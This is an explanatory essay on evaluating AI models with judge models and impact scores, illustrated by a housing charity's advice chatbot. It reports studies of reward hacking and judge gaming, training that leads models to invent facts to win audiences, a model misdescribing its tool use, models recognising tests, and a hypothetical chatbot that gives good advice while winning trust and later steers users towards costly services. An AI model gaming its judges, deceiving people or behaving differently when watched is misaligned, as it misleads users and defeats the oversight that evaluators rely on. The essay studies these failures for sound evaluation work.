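1. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or good and bad items get nearly the same scores, don't use the new judge.
2. If the order of the items changes more than it does when one version scores them twice, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
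3. If only the average has moved, recalibrate the scores.

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the reference items, and the checks indicated that it needed recalibration. On the larger set of proposals the shift was 0.73, and the two versions disagreed about whether 33% of the proposals passed. Recalibration reduced this to 19%. For Gemma, the shift had been larger on the reference items than on the proposals, so a small reference set seems to show the kind of change more reliably than its size.

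A provider may also update a judge without telling anyone. If the average score then falls, the charity can't tell whether its chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixes reference items that have fixed human labels in with the new outputs. A change in the chatbot can't affect these items, so if the gap between their scores and their labels changes, the judge must have changed.

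If someone checks that gap after every new score, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has many chances to give one. In Li's experiments, the usual rolling test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge is the same as before, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The reference items have to appear often enough to reveal a change in the judge before falling scores raise an alarm about the chatbot.

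A fixed set can't replace the random gold set, because it contains none of the chatbot's new replies. It also becomes less reliable over time, because a newer judge's training data may include the outcomes of some reference items. Zhang and Yang found that the new Qwen recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the old one. The correct score for an item can change too. Before May 2026, a reply saying that a landlord in England could evict a tenant without giving a reason could deserve a good score. A judge trained on the new law would give that reply a lower score, and a monitor using the old label would report the improvement as drift. Each reference item therefore needs a date, and someone has to review its value when the law or the facts change.

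## What happens when a model is trained to raise its predicted impact?

When developers train a model to raise its predicted impact, the prediction usually goes up, but the real impact of its outputs may improve much less, stay the same or get worse. Part of this gap appears even without training, when someone picks the output with the highest score.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose the housing charity has its chatbot write 100 replies to the same question and sends the one that the judge scores highest. The replies' true impact averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors also average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they don't depend on a reply's true impact. On average, the winning reply scores about 3.5, but its true impact is about 1.8.

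Each score is the true impact plus an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and 2.5 × 1.41 is about 3.5. A reply can score that high because it is good, because the judge's error happens to favour it, or both. If impact and error both follow a bell curve, the real part of the score is

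Expected true impact = score × variance of true impact / (variance of true impact + variance of errors)

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winning score is real.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats their simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

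A random gold set would not reveal this problem, because the judge's errors average zero across all the replies. The charity would have to follow up the replies it picked. Picking by score is still worthwhile, since a random reply would have an average impact of 0:

| Replies to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
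| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy moves each estimate towards the average, and moves noisier estimates further. This changes the expected impact, but it can change the order only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a reply about a deposit scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and a plan for a tenants' campaign scores 3 with a typical error of 2. The formula multiplies the first score by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, so the estimate for the reply becomes 1.6 and the estimate for the plan becomes 0.6.

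### How training makes it worse

In the table, choosing from more replies always produces a better winner. This can stop being true if the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 cites an invented court ruling, which does no good or harm in itself, and the judge gives every such reply 20 extra points. With 100 replies to choose from, there is usually no invented ruling, and the winner's true impact averages 1.6. With 1,000 replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one cites an invented ruling, and such a reply always wins when present. This lowers the winner's average true impact to 1.0.

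Training has a larger effect than picking from a fixed set of replies because it changes what the model writes. In a typical method, the model writes several replies to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, with the process repeated many times. If one reply in 1,000 contains an invented ruling, that share stays the same in a fixed set. In training, the model writes more of these replies because they keep scoring higher, until most replies may contain an invented ruling.

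Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of effect at OpenAI. They studied reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. Because human ratings were expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones, either by training or by picking the best of *n* answers. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. For picking the best of *n*, the large model's score followed the formula

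Score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model originally wrote. The early gain in the score depends on α, and the later decline depends on β. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the small model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors like those in the first example can't explain the fall, because they only make the true score rise more slowly. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage.

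### What later studies found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the true gain from preference data grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A thousand comparisons involve at most 2,000 different answers, so even a perfect analysis can only find the best of those. As the table above shows, the best of a much larger pool is only slightly better. By this formula, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

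In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues tested picking and reweighting answers, not training a model, but their result suggests that someone with a few hundred known outcomes should stop optimising an impact score early.

The effect is easy to see in mathematics, because an answer is either right or wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school math problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how the smaller model did on new problems before and after 150 training steps.

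| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training with better judges reduced accuracy less, but no judge produced a clear improvement. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the larger of the two trained models correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded that model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could learn from this kind of training. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with that reward, so only its decline, not its failure to improve, can be attributed to the judges.

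*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) explains that this happens because a judge that only reads a finished answer measures how plausible it is. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge of impact has no single correct answer to commit to, but it could at least write down what the law says before it reads a reply about eviction.

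Developers often give a judge model a checklist for grading answers to open-ended questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned points that the checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge had often given these points to answers that met only part of a criterion. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

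A stronger judge did not make up for what the checklist left out. After training with the stronger judge, models judging with the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while models judging without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An impact judge that adds up listed benefits could encourage the same change. SafetyAnalyst, for example, counted one benefit of the phishing answer three times, and training could teach a model to write answers that produce many such duplicates.

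A judge that overrates every output by the same amount is less dangerous. If it always adds 1.2 points, the score can't rise while the true impact falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore treats a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores as the warning sign. This check misses any trick that inflates both judges' scores equally.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The title refers to competitive success at the cost of alignment. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

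The model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character chose the version they would buy, vote for or like. El and Zou's first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the version that most characters chose. Their second, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the characters said about the two versions.

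El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on new material, where equally good models would each be chosen 50% of the time. Qwen trained with text feedback was chosen 50.5% of the time in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. For Llama trained the same way, the figures were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%.

GPT-4o measured the harm by checking each text for specific problems. "Disinformation" meant any number or statistic that was not in the source, and "misrepresentation" meant an unfair or deceptive sales practice. GPT-4o also looked for populist slogans and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. Its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 sampled texts. The table shows the share of texts with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

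| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

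The study's best-known figures make the trade-off in sales look stronger than it was. The summary sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain, trained with rejection fine-tuning, had a misrepresentation rate of 2.41%, up from 2.28%. That is about one extra pitch in 1,000, less than the variation between repeated checks. The trade-off is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where the version that gained 7.5 points also wrote almost three times as many posts with invented figures.

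El and Zou repeated the experiment, describing the audience by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biography. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Both experiments compared the trained model with the untrained one. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen versions would have shown how much of the rise came from the audience's choices rather than from further training of any kind.

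El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. The simulation seems to have predicted people's preferences quite well, although nobody actually bought anything. This accuracy doesn't help buyers, because a description that invents a silicone case may well sell better than an honest one.

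### Feedback after the outcome

RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) examines what happens to the buyers. In ordinary training on user feedback, people rate a conversation before they know how their decision will turn out, so they have to guess, and the chatbot's reply influences the guess. If the chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating. Training then makes such replies more common.

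Liang and colleagues changed when the user gives the rating:

1. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. The simulated user sees this outcome and only then rates the chatbot.

Each decision received a score for its value, separate from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying €500 when the cheapest suitable option was €400 scored 0.8.

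Training on immediate ratings pushed the value of simulated purchases below zero. With hindsight ratings, the value rose during training and ended above zero. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature. After choosing a product, they learned whether it had the feature and decided whether to keep it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
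|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. These early ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. They did for the other chatbot, so its early ratings were more informative.

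Hindsight training can help even when the outcome is simulated, because the model that simulates it doesn't have to see the conversation. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the television has 8K resolution, that doesn't change the simulator's prediction of what the television has. The prediction may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more wrong by sounding optimistic.

The simulator's existing mistakes can still raise the chatbot's score. If a simulator of housing disputes wrongly assumed courts always side with tenants, training would teach the chatbot to send people to court. The shop was also an easy case, because a television either has the feature or it doesn't. Predicting whether a tenant will keep her home is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough for long chains of events.

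### Scientific Thinker

The idea generator of Tong and colleagues, Scientific Thinker, is the closest of these examples to direct training on predicted impact. It reads the title and abstract of a research paper and proposes a follow-up, also written as a title and abstract. It writes several ideas for each paper, and Scientific Judge, which learned from citation counts, compares every pair. The reward for an idea is

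Reward = ideas it beats / (number of ideas − 1)

If one of five ideas beats three of the others, its reward is 0.75. The average reward is always 0.5, however good the ideas are, so it can't show whether they are improving overall. Comparing the ideas with fixed reference items could show a change, but if Scientific Thinker had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its ideas would also score above the references.

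Tong and colleagues tested the result with three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which voted on which idea had more potential impact. The larger version of Scientific Thinker beat the same model before training on 81.5% of 200 papers, and the smaller version did so on 76.5%. The results were similar on papers published after those used in training, at 83.0% and 76.0%.

They also trained the larger version with a judge that had not learned from citations. The trained model still beat the untrained one on 73.0% of the first set of papers and 70.5% of the later ones, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't require any information about real impact. The model may have learned more about what makes a good idea, or about what language models rate highly.

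Nobody carried out the ideas or counted their citations, so the experiment did not measure real impact. Tong and colleagues list the lack of experimental validation as a limitation. This limitation is serious because the model-written ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* lost their early lead once researchers carried them out. Scientific Judge also learned from abstracts of finished papers, which report what the work achieved. Scientific Thinker writes abstracts for work that nobody has done, so it could win comparisons by describing greater achievements.

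### What separates these cases

The examples differ in the outcome that the reward predicts and in whether the model can influence the prediction without changing that outcome.

| Case | What earns a reward | How the model could earn it without doing more good |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | The judge thinks the answer is right | Write more convincing wrong answers |
| Simulated audiences | The characters choose the text | Invent facts that the characters can't check |
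| Shop advice, rated immediately | The customer expects to be satisfied | Raise the customer's hopes |
| Shop advice, rated in hindsight | The customer is satisfied with the simulated outcome | Recommend products that the simulator overrates |
| Research ideas | The judge expects more citations | Promise better results |

With the simulated audiences, the main problem is the choice of outcome. A model rewarded for predicted sales would be rewarded for a false pitch that sells, even if the predictions were perfect, so making the simulated audience more accurate would not protect buyers. The reward would have to depend on something that matters to them, such as whether they keep the product. A housing charity would face the same problem if it rewarded its chatbot for replies that tenants are likely to follow, because tenants also follow bad advice.

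In the mathematics and the immediately rated shop advice cases, the aim is reasonable, but the prediction depends on the text the model is learning to write. A judge that works out its own answer first, or a simulator that never sees the conversation, makes the prediction harder to manipulate. The charity could do something similar with two models. One would play the tenant, read the reply and decide what to do. The other would see only her decision, her circumstances and the current law, and predict what happens. If the reply cited an invented court ruling, the simulated tenant might believe it and stop paying rent. The second model would have no record of the ruling and would predict an eviction, so the reply would get a low score.

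This separation is harder for research ideas. An idea's outcome depends on the idea itself, but until someone tries it, the judge can assess it only from the model's description.

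## Does a good impact score show that a model is aligned?

A good impact score is only weak evidence that a model is aligned. The score is an estimate of the effects of a sample of the model's outputs, whereas alignment is about the aims the model pursues.

Suppose the housing charity scores 10,000 of its chatbot's replies, corrects the average with follow-up calls and gets a clearly positive result. To conclude that the chatbot is aligned, the charity would have to assume that:

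1. the scored replies are typical of what the chatbot writes in real use
2. the scores track the replies' realised impact
3. the score weighs outcomes by the right values
4. the replies do good because the chatbot has the aims the charity wants it to have

If only the last assumption is false, the chatbot still does good, but for reasons that may not persist. If any of the others is false, the charity may also be wrong that the chatbot does good.

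### When the average hides a disaster

Suppose one reply in a million does 2,000,000 points of damage and every other reply is worth +1. The true average is

(999,999 × 1 − 2,000,000) / 1,000,000 ≈ −1

so the chatbot does more harm than good. A random sample of 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of missing the bad one. Every reply in the sample then scores 1, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero because the scores don't vary. If the sample does contain the bad reply, the average is about −199. No sample of this size can give an answer close to −1.

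| Replies scored | Chance of including at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

When a sample contains no disasters, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on their rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 3 in 10,000 here. But if disasters this bad happened at that rate, the average would be about −599. So the charity can't be confident that the average is even positive unless it knows how bad the worst reply could be.

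People query language models billions of times a day, so a one-in-a-million failure could happen thousands of times daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested for failures that a single test would miss. Five small open models received 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When the models answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

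A language model decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of the requests. False alarms could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it, because Olmo 3 7B reached only 17.9% on the same test.

Rare conversations are hard to find for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 false ones.

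Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper way to estimate rare harms. They altered a model's internal state to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

P(harm) ≈ average of [*h* × P(answer from the real model) / P(answer from the unsafe version)]

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling.

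The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Rephrasing a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This was the worst of 25 rewrites, so chance may have exaggerated the increase. Still, a million tenants would phrase the same question in far more than 25 ways, and a test with one fixed wording could miss a dangerous one.

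Testers often search for prompts that make a model fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues try to do both in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), without access to a model's internals. Their method sends random prompts, keeps those that lead to the most extreme answers, tries similar prompts, and repeats. If three stages each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the remaining answers are extreme enough to count, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

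As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models write far too much. But a program that measures an answer's length can't measure its effects, such as whether a tenant lost her home. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

### Real conversations and recognisable tests

Starting from real conversations can make the scored outputs more typical. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write another. A grader model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers repeated the measurement on real traffic.

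In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A comparison with an older test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was possible only for disallowed content such as sexual material, where the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%.

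Some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a browser tool as a calculator but presenting the action as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering might fix.

The same grader measured the rates before and after release, so the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader doesn't detect. OpenAI also says that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which would include the one-in-a-million disaster.

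Real conversations have another advantage, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This shows that it can recognise tests, but not that it behaves better in them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions. If a model does behave better in tests, its test scores are an upper limit on how well it behaves in real use. The charity can reduce this risk by scoring replies to real tenants instead of replies to made-up questions.

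### The same answer for different people

Even when the replies are typical, their scores may not match their actual effects. In the studies of research papers and ideas, judges' predictions ranged from fairly accurate to useless. Advice is also hard to score because the judge often knows nothing about the person who will act on it.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much this matters. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one. The table shows the approximate average ratings.

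| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Health advice, with the profile | Financial advice, with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes entirely from the information the judge had.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users can solve this problem by telling the chatbot about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the rating given with the full profile rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating given without it. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would share, mainly because the two lists were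 nearly the same.

Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of experts. A judge might lower its rating for any answer after reading a list of someone's misfortunes, even if the answer suited that person well. The higher ratings for some low-vulnerability users suggest that o3 did more than react to misfortunes, but only expert ratings or real outcomes could confirm this.

The ratings also don't compare an answer with what would happen without it, and doing so could change the result for the people at most risk. If the chatbot is no help, a tenant with savings can pay a solicitor, but a tenant with no money and no one to ask may have no other source of advice. A "somewhat unsafe" answer could still leave the poorer tenant better off than no answer, and its expected impact could even be higher for her than for the richer tenant.

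A random sample will contain few of the most vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, so the charity's 10,000 replies might include about 33 such cases if its users were similar. To learn how the chatbot affects these tenants, the charity will have to search for their cases specifically.

Scoring replies one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked for ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and never learned to write their own. Each message might score well on its own. Some users later regretted sending what the AI had drafted, and one common complaint was "it wasn't me".

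### Whose values weigh the outcomes?

Even if a judge predicts every outcome correctly, its impact score also depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose a reply benefits the tenant by 17 points and harms her landlord by 20. A tenants' charity that counts only its clients would score the reply at +17, while a court service that counts both sides equally would score it at −3. The charity could therefore call the chatbot aligned while the court service called it misaligned, even though both used the same predictions.

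The score depends on the value judgments of the people who choose and rate the reference items. Housing advisers who agree that stopping an unlawful lock-out is worth +40 are probably thinking mainly of the tenant, and a panel that included landlords might choose other examples or values. Even people in the same profession disagree. OpenAI reports that mental health clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable.

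*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes safety benchmarking as a normative process that connects abstract values to real-world outcomes. Many tests omit the hardest part of that process. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that benchmarks rarely score failures by severity. Without severity scoring, a benchmark could count sending a rude email and emptying a bank account as one failure each.

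If the prompt doesn't specify any values, the judge applies its own. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested what changes models' moral decisions. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the description by spelling out the consequences ("to prevent greater loss of life"), describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family.

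All three changes made models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models shifted most when the description spelled out the consequences. In a survey of 132 people, participants shifted least in that case, by 8.3 points, compared with 12.2 when family was involved and 10.5 when the suffering was vivid.

The survey used only 20 dilemmas, so the order of the human figures is uncertain. The 8.3-point shift is also within the usual range for models. The study suggests that many models give consequences more weight relative to family and emotion than people do, but not that they all give consequences more weight in absolute terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, responded more strongly to emotion and family. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less affected by these changes than their older ones.

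Even so, the result is a concern for impact scoring, because an impact judge starts by listing the consequences. Suppose a chatbot advises the tenant to forge a rent receipt that would save her home. A list of outcomes would show a large benefit and a small risk of getting caught. The total would not reflect that forgery is wrong unless someone counted that as a harm or added a separate rule.

Letting several models discuss the score could make this worse. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed moral dilemmas in groups for six rounds. All six models tested were more willing in groups than alone to accept harm to a few people for the sake of overall welfare. A panel whose members score separately would avoid this particular effect.

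*Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to work out how models trade one outcome against another. It inferred how much models value different quantities of things, including human lives in different countries, then fitted a logarithmic curve for each kind of thing and calculated "exchange rates" between them. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States significantly less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. A judge that used these rates would score the same medical advice differently depending on where the reader lived.

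The shape of the curve would distort the scores too. On a logarithmic scale, the 9 extra lives saved in going from 1 to 10 add as much value as the 90 extra lives saved in going from 10 to 100. A single curve may also be too simple, since other researchers found that several rankings predict models' choices better than one.

How well such measurements predict behaviour depends on the model. A researcher named Tim, writing on the forum LessWrong, fitted the Bradley–Terry model to language models' choices between 3,302 values, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". The rankings predicted 88.1% of new choices by Grok-4 but only 62.4% of those by o4-mini, where guessing would get 50%. Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to the values each model ranked highly. This mostly did not make the models more willing to answer, perhaps because their refusals follow something closer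 to fixed rules.

Asking a judge to describe its values may not help either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, cites earlier research in which models' stated moral positions differed from their decisions. The charity would learn more by giving the judge pairs of outcomes with an agreed answer and checking which it prefers.

### Good effects without good aims

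If the scored replies were typical, the predictions were accurate and everyone accepted the values, the charity would know that its chatbot does good, but not why.

A weak chatbot that tells every tenant to see a lawyer does little harm, whatever its aims. A capable chatbot that tries to help can still cause people to lose their homes if it has learned an outdated law. And a chatbot that pursues its operator's profits might give excellent advice and get a good impact score while it is winning users' trust, then start steering them towards expensive services.

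A good score is weaker evidence that the charity's chatbot is aligned if a misaligned chatbot would often get one too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the charity starts out 80% confident that its chatbot is aligned, and that an aligned chatbot has a 95% chance of a good score.

| Chance that a misaligned chatbot gets a good score | Confidence in alignment after a good score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
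| 90% | 81% |

The first row would apply if misaligned chatbots usually did visible harm, and the second if they were usually useful for now. In the second case, scoring another 10,000 replies of the same kind would add little, because aligned and misaligned chatbots would probably both do well again. The charity would learn more from situations where different aims lead to different replies. For example, if the operator sells legal insurance, the charity could look at replies to tenants who would do better with free advice.

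### Is the score measuring capability?

A score might also improve only because the model has become more capable. A newer chatbot could give better housing advice because it knows more law, even if its aims haven't changed. Research on safety tests has found the same difficulty, though the link between scores and capability isn't consistent.

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. If a safety test measures a distinct quality, its ranking of models should resemble the rankings from other tests of that quality more than those from tests of reasoning or knowledge. But rankings from tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

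In one bias test, for example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Models' rankings on this test were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

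Refusal was an exception, so capability doesn't explain everything that safety tests measure. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but that the two tendencies were distinct.

The study also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a language model to score both tests predicted similar rankings better than covering the same subject did. Many of the refusal tests use model judges, so the effects of scoring method and subject are hard to separate. Still, if model judges give a chatbot good scores for both impact and honesty, the second score may add less evidence than it seems to, because the judges may share the same errors.

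*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It measures capability with tests of general and scientific knowledge and compares the scores with three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, first 20 or 21 models | Correlation with capability, 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeding at ordinary tasks | +0.60 | – |
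| Not blackmailing or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting attempts to get around safety rules | +0.08 | +0.34 |

More capable models were better at ordinary tasks, but not consistently safer. The two safety correlations changed a lot when Wang and colleagues added more models, though the changes could be due to chance. Two other safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared among 18.

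A scoring rule can also make an incapable model look safe. One of the tests, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, although it was one of the weakest on scientific questions. On another test, it withstood only 32% of attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions. Some of its AgentHarm score may therefore come from harmful tasks that it tried and failed to complete.

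A third test asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour by other agents. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 69 out of 100, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested. Similarly, a chatbot that tells every tenant to see a lawyer could do well on a badly designed impact score.

Equally capable models can still differ in safety. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how well they resisted attempts to get around safety rules. The adjustment used only knowledge tests, so some of the difference between developers may come from other abilities. Training choices may well matter too, and comparing equally capable models is a better way to look for their effects than comparing an old model with a new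 one.

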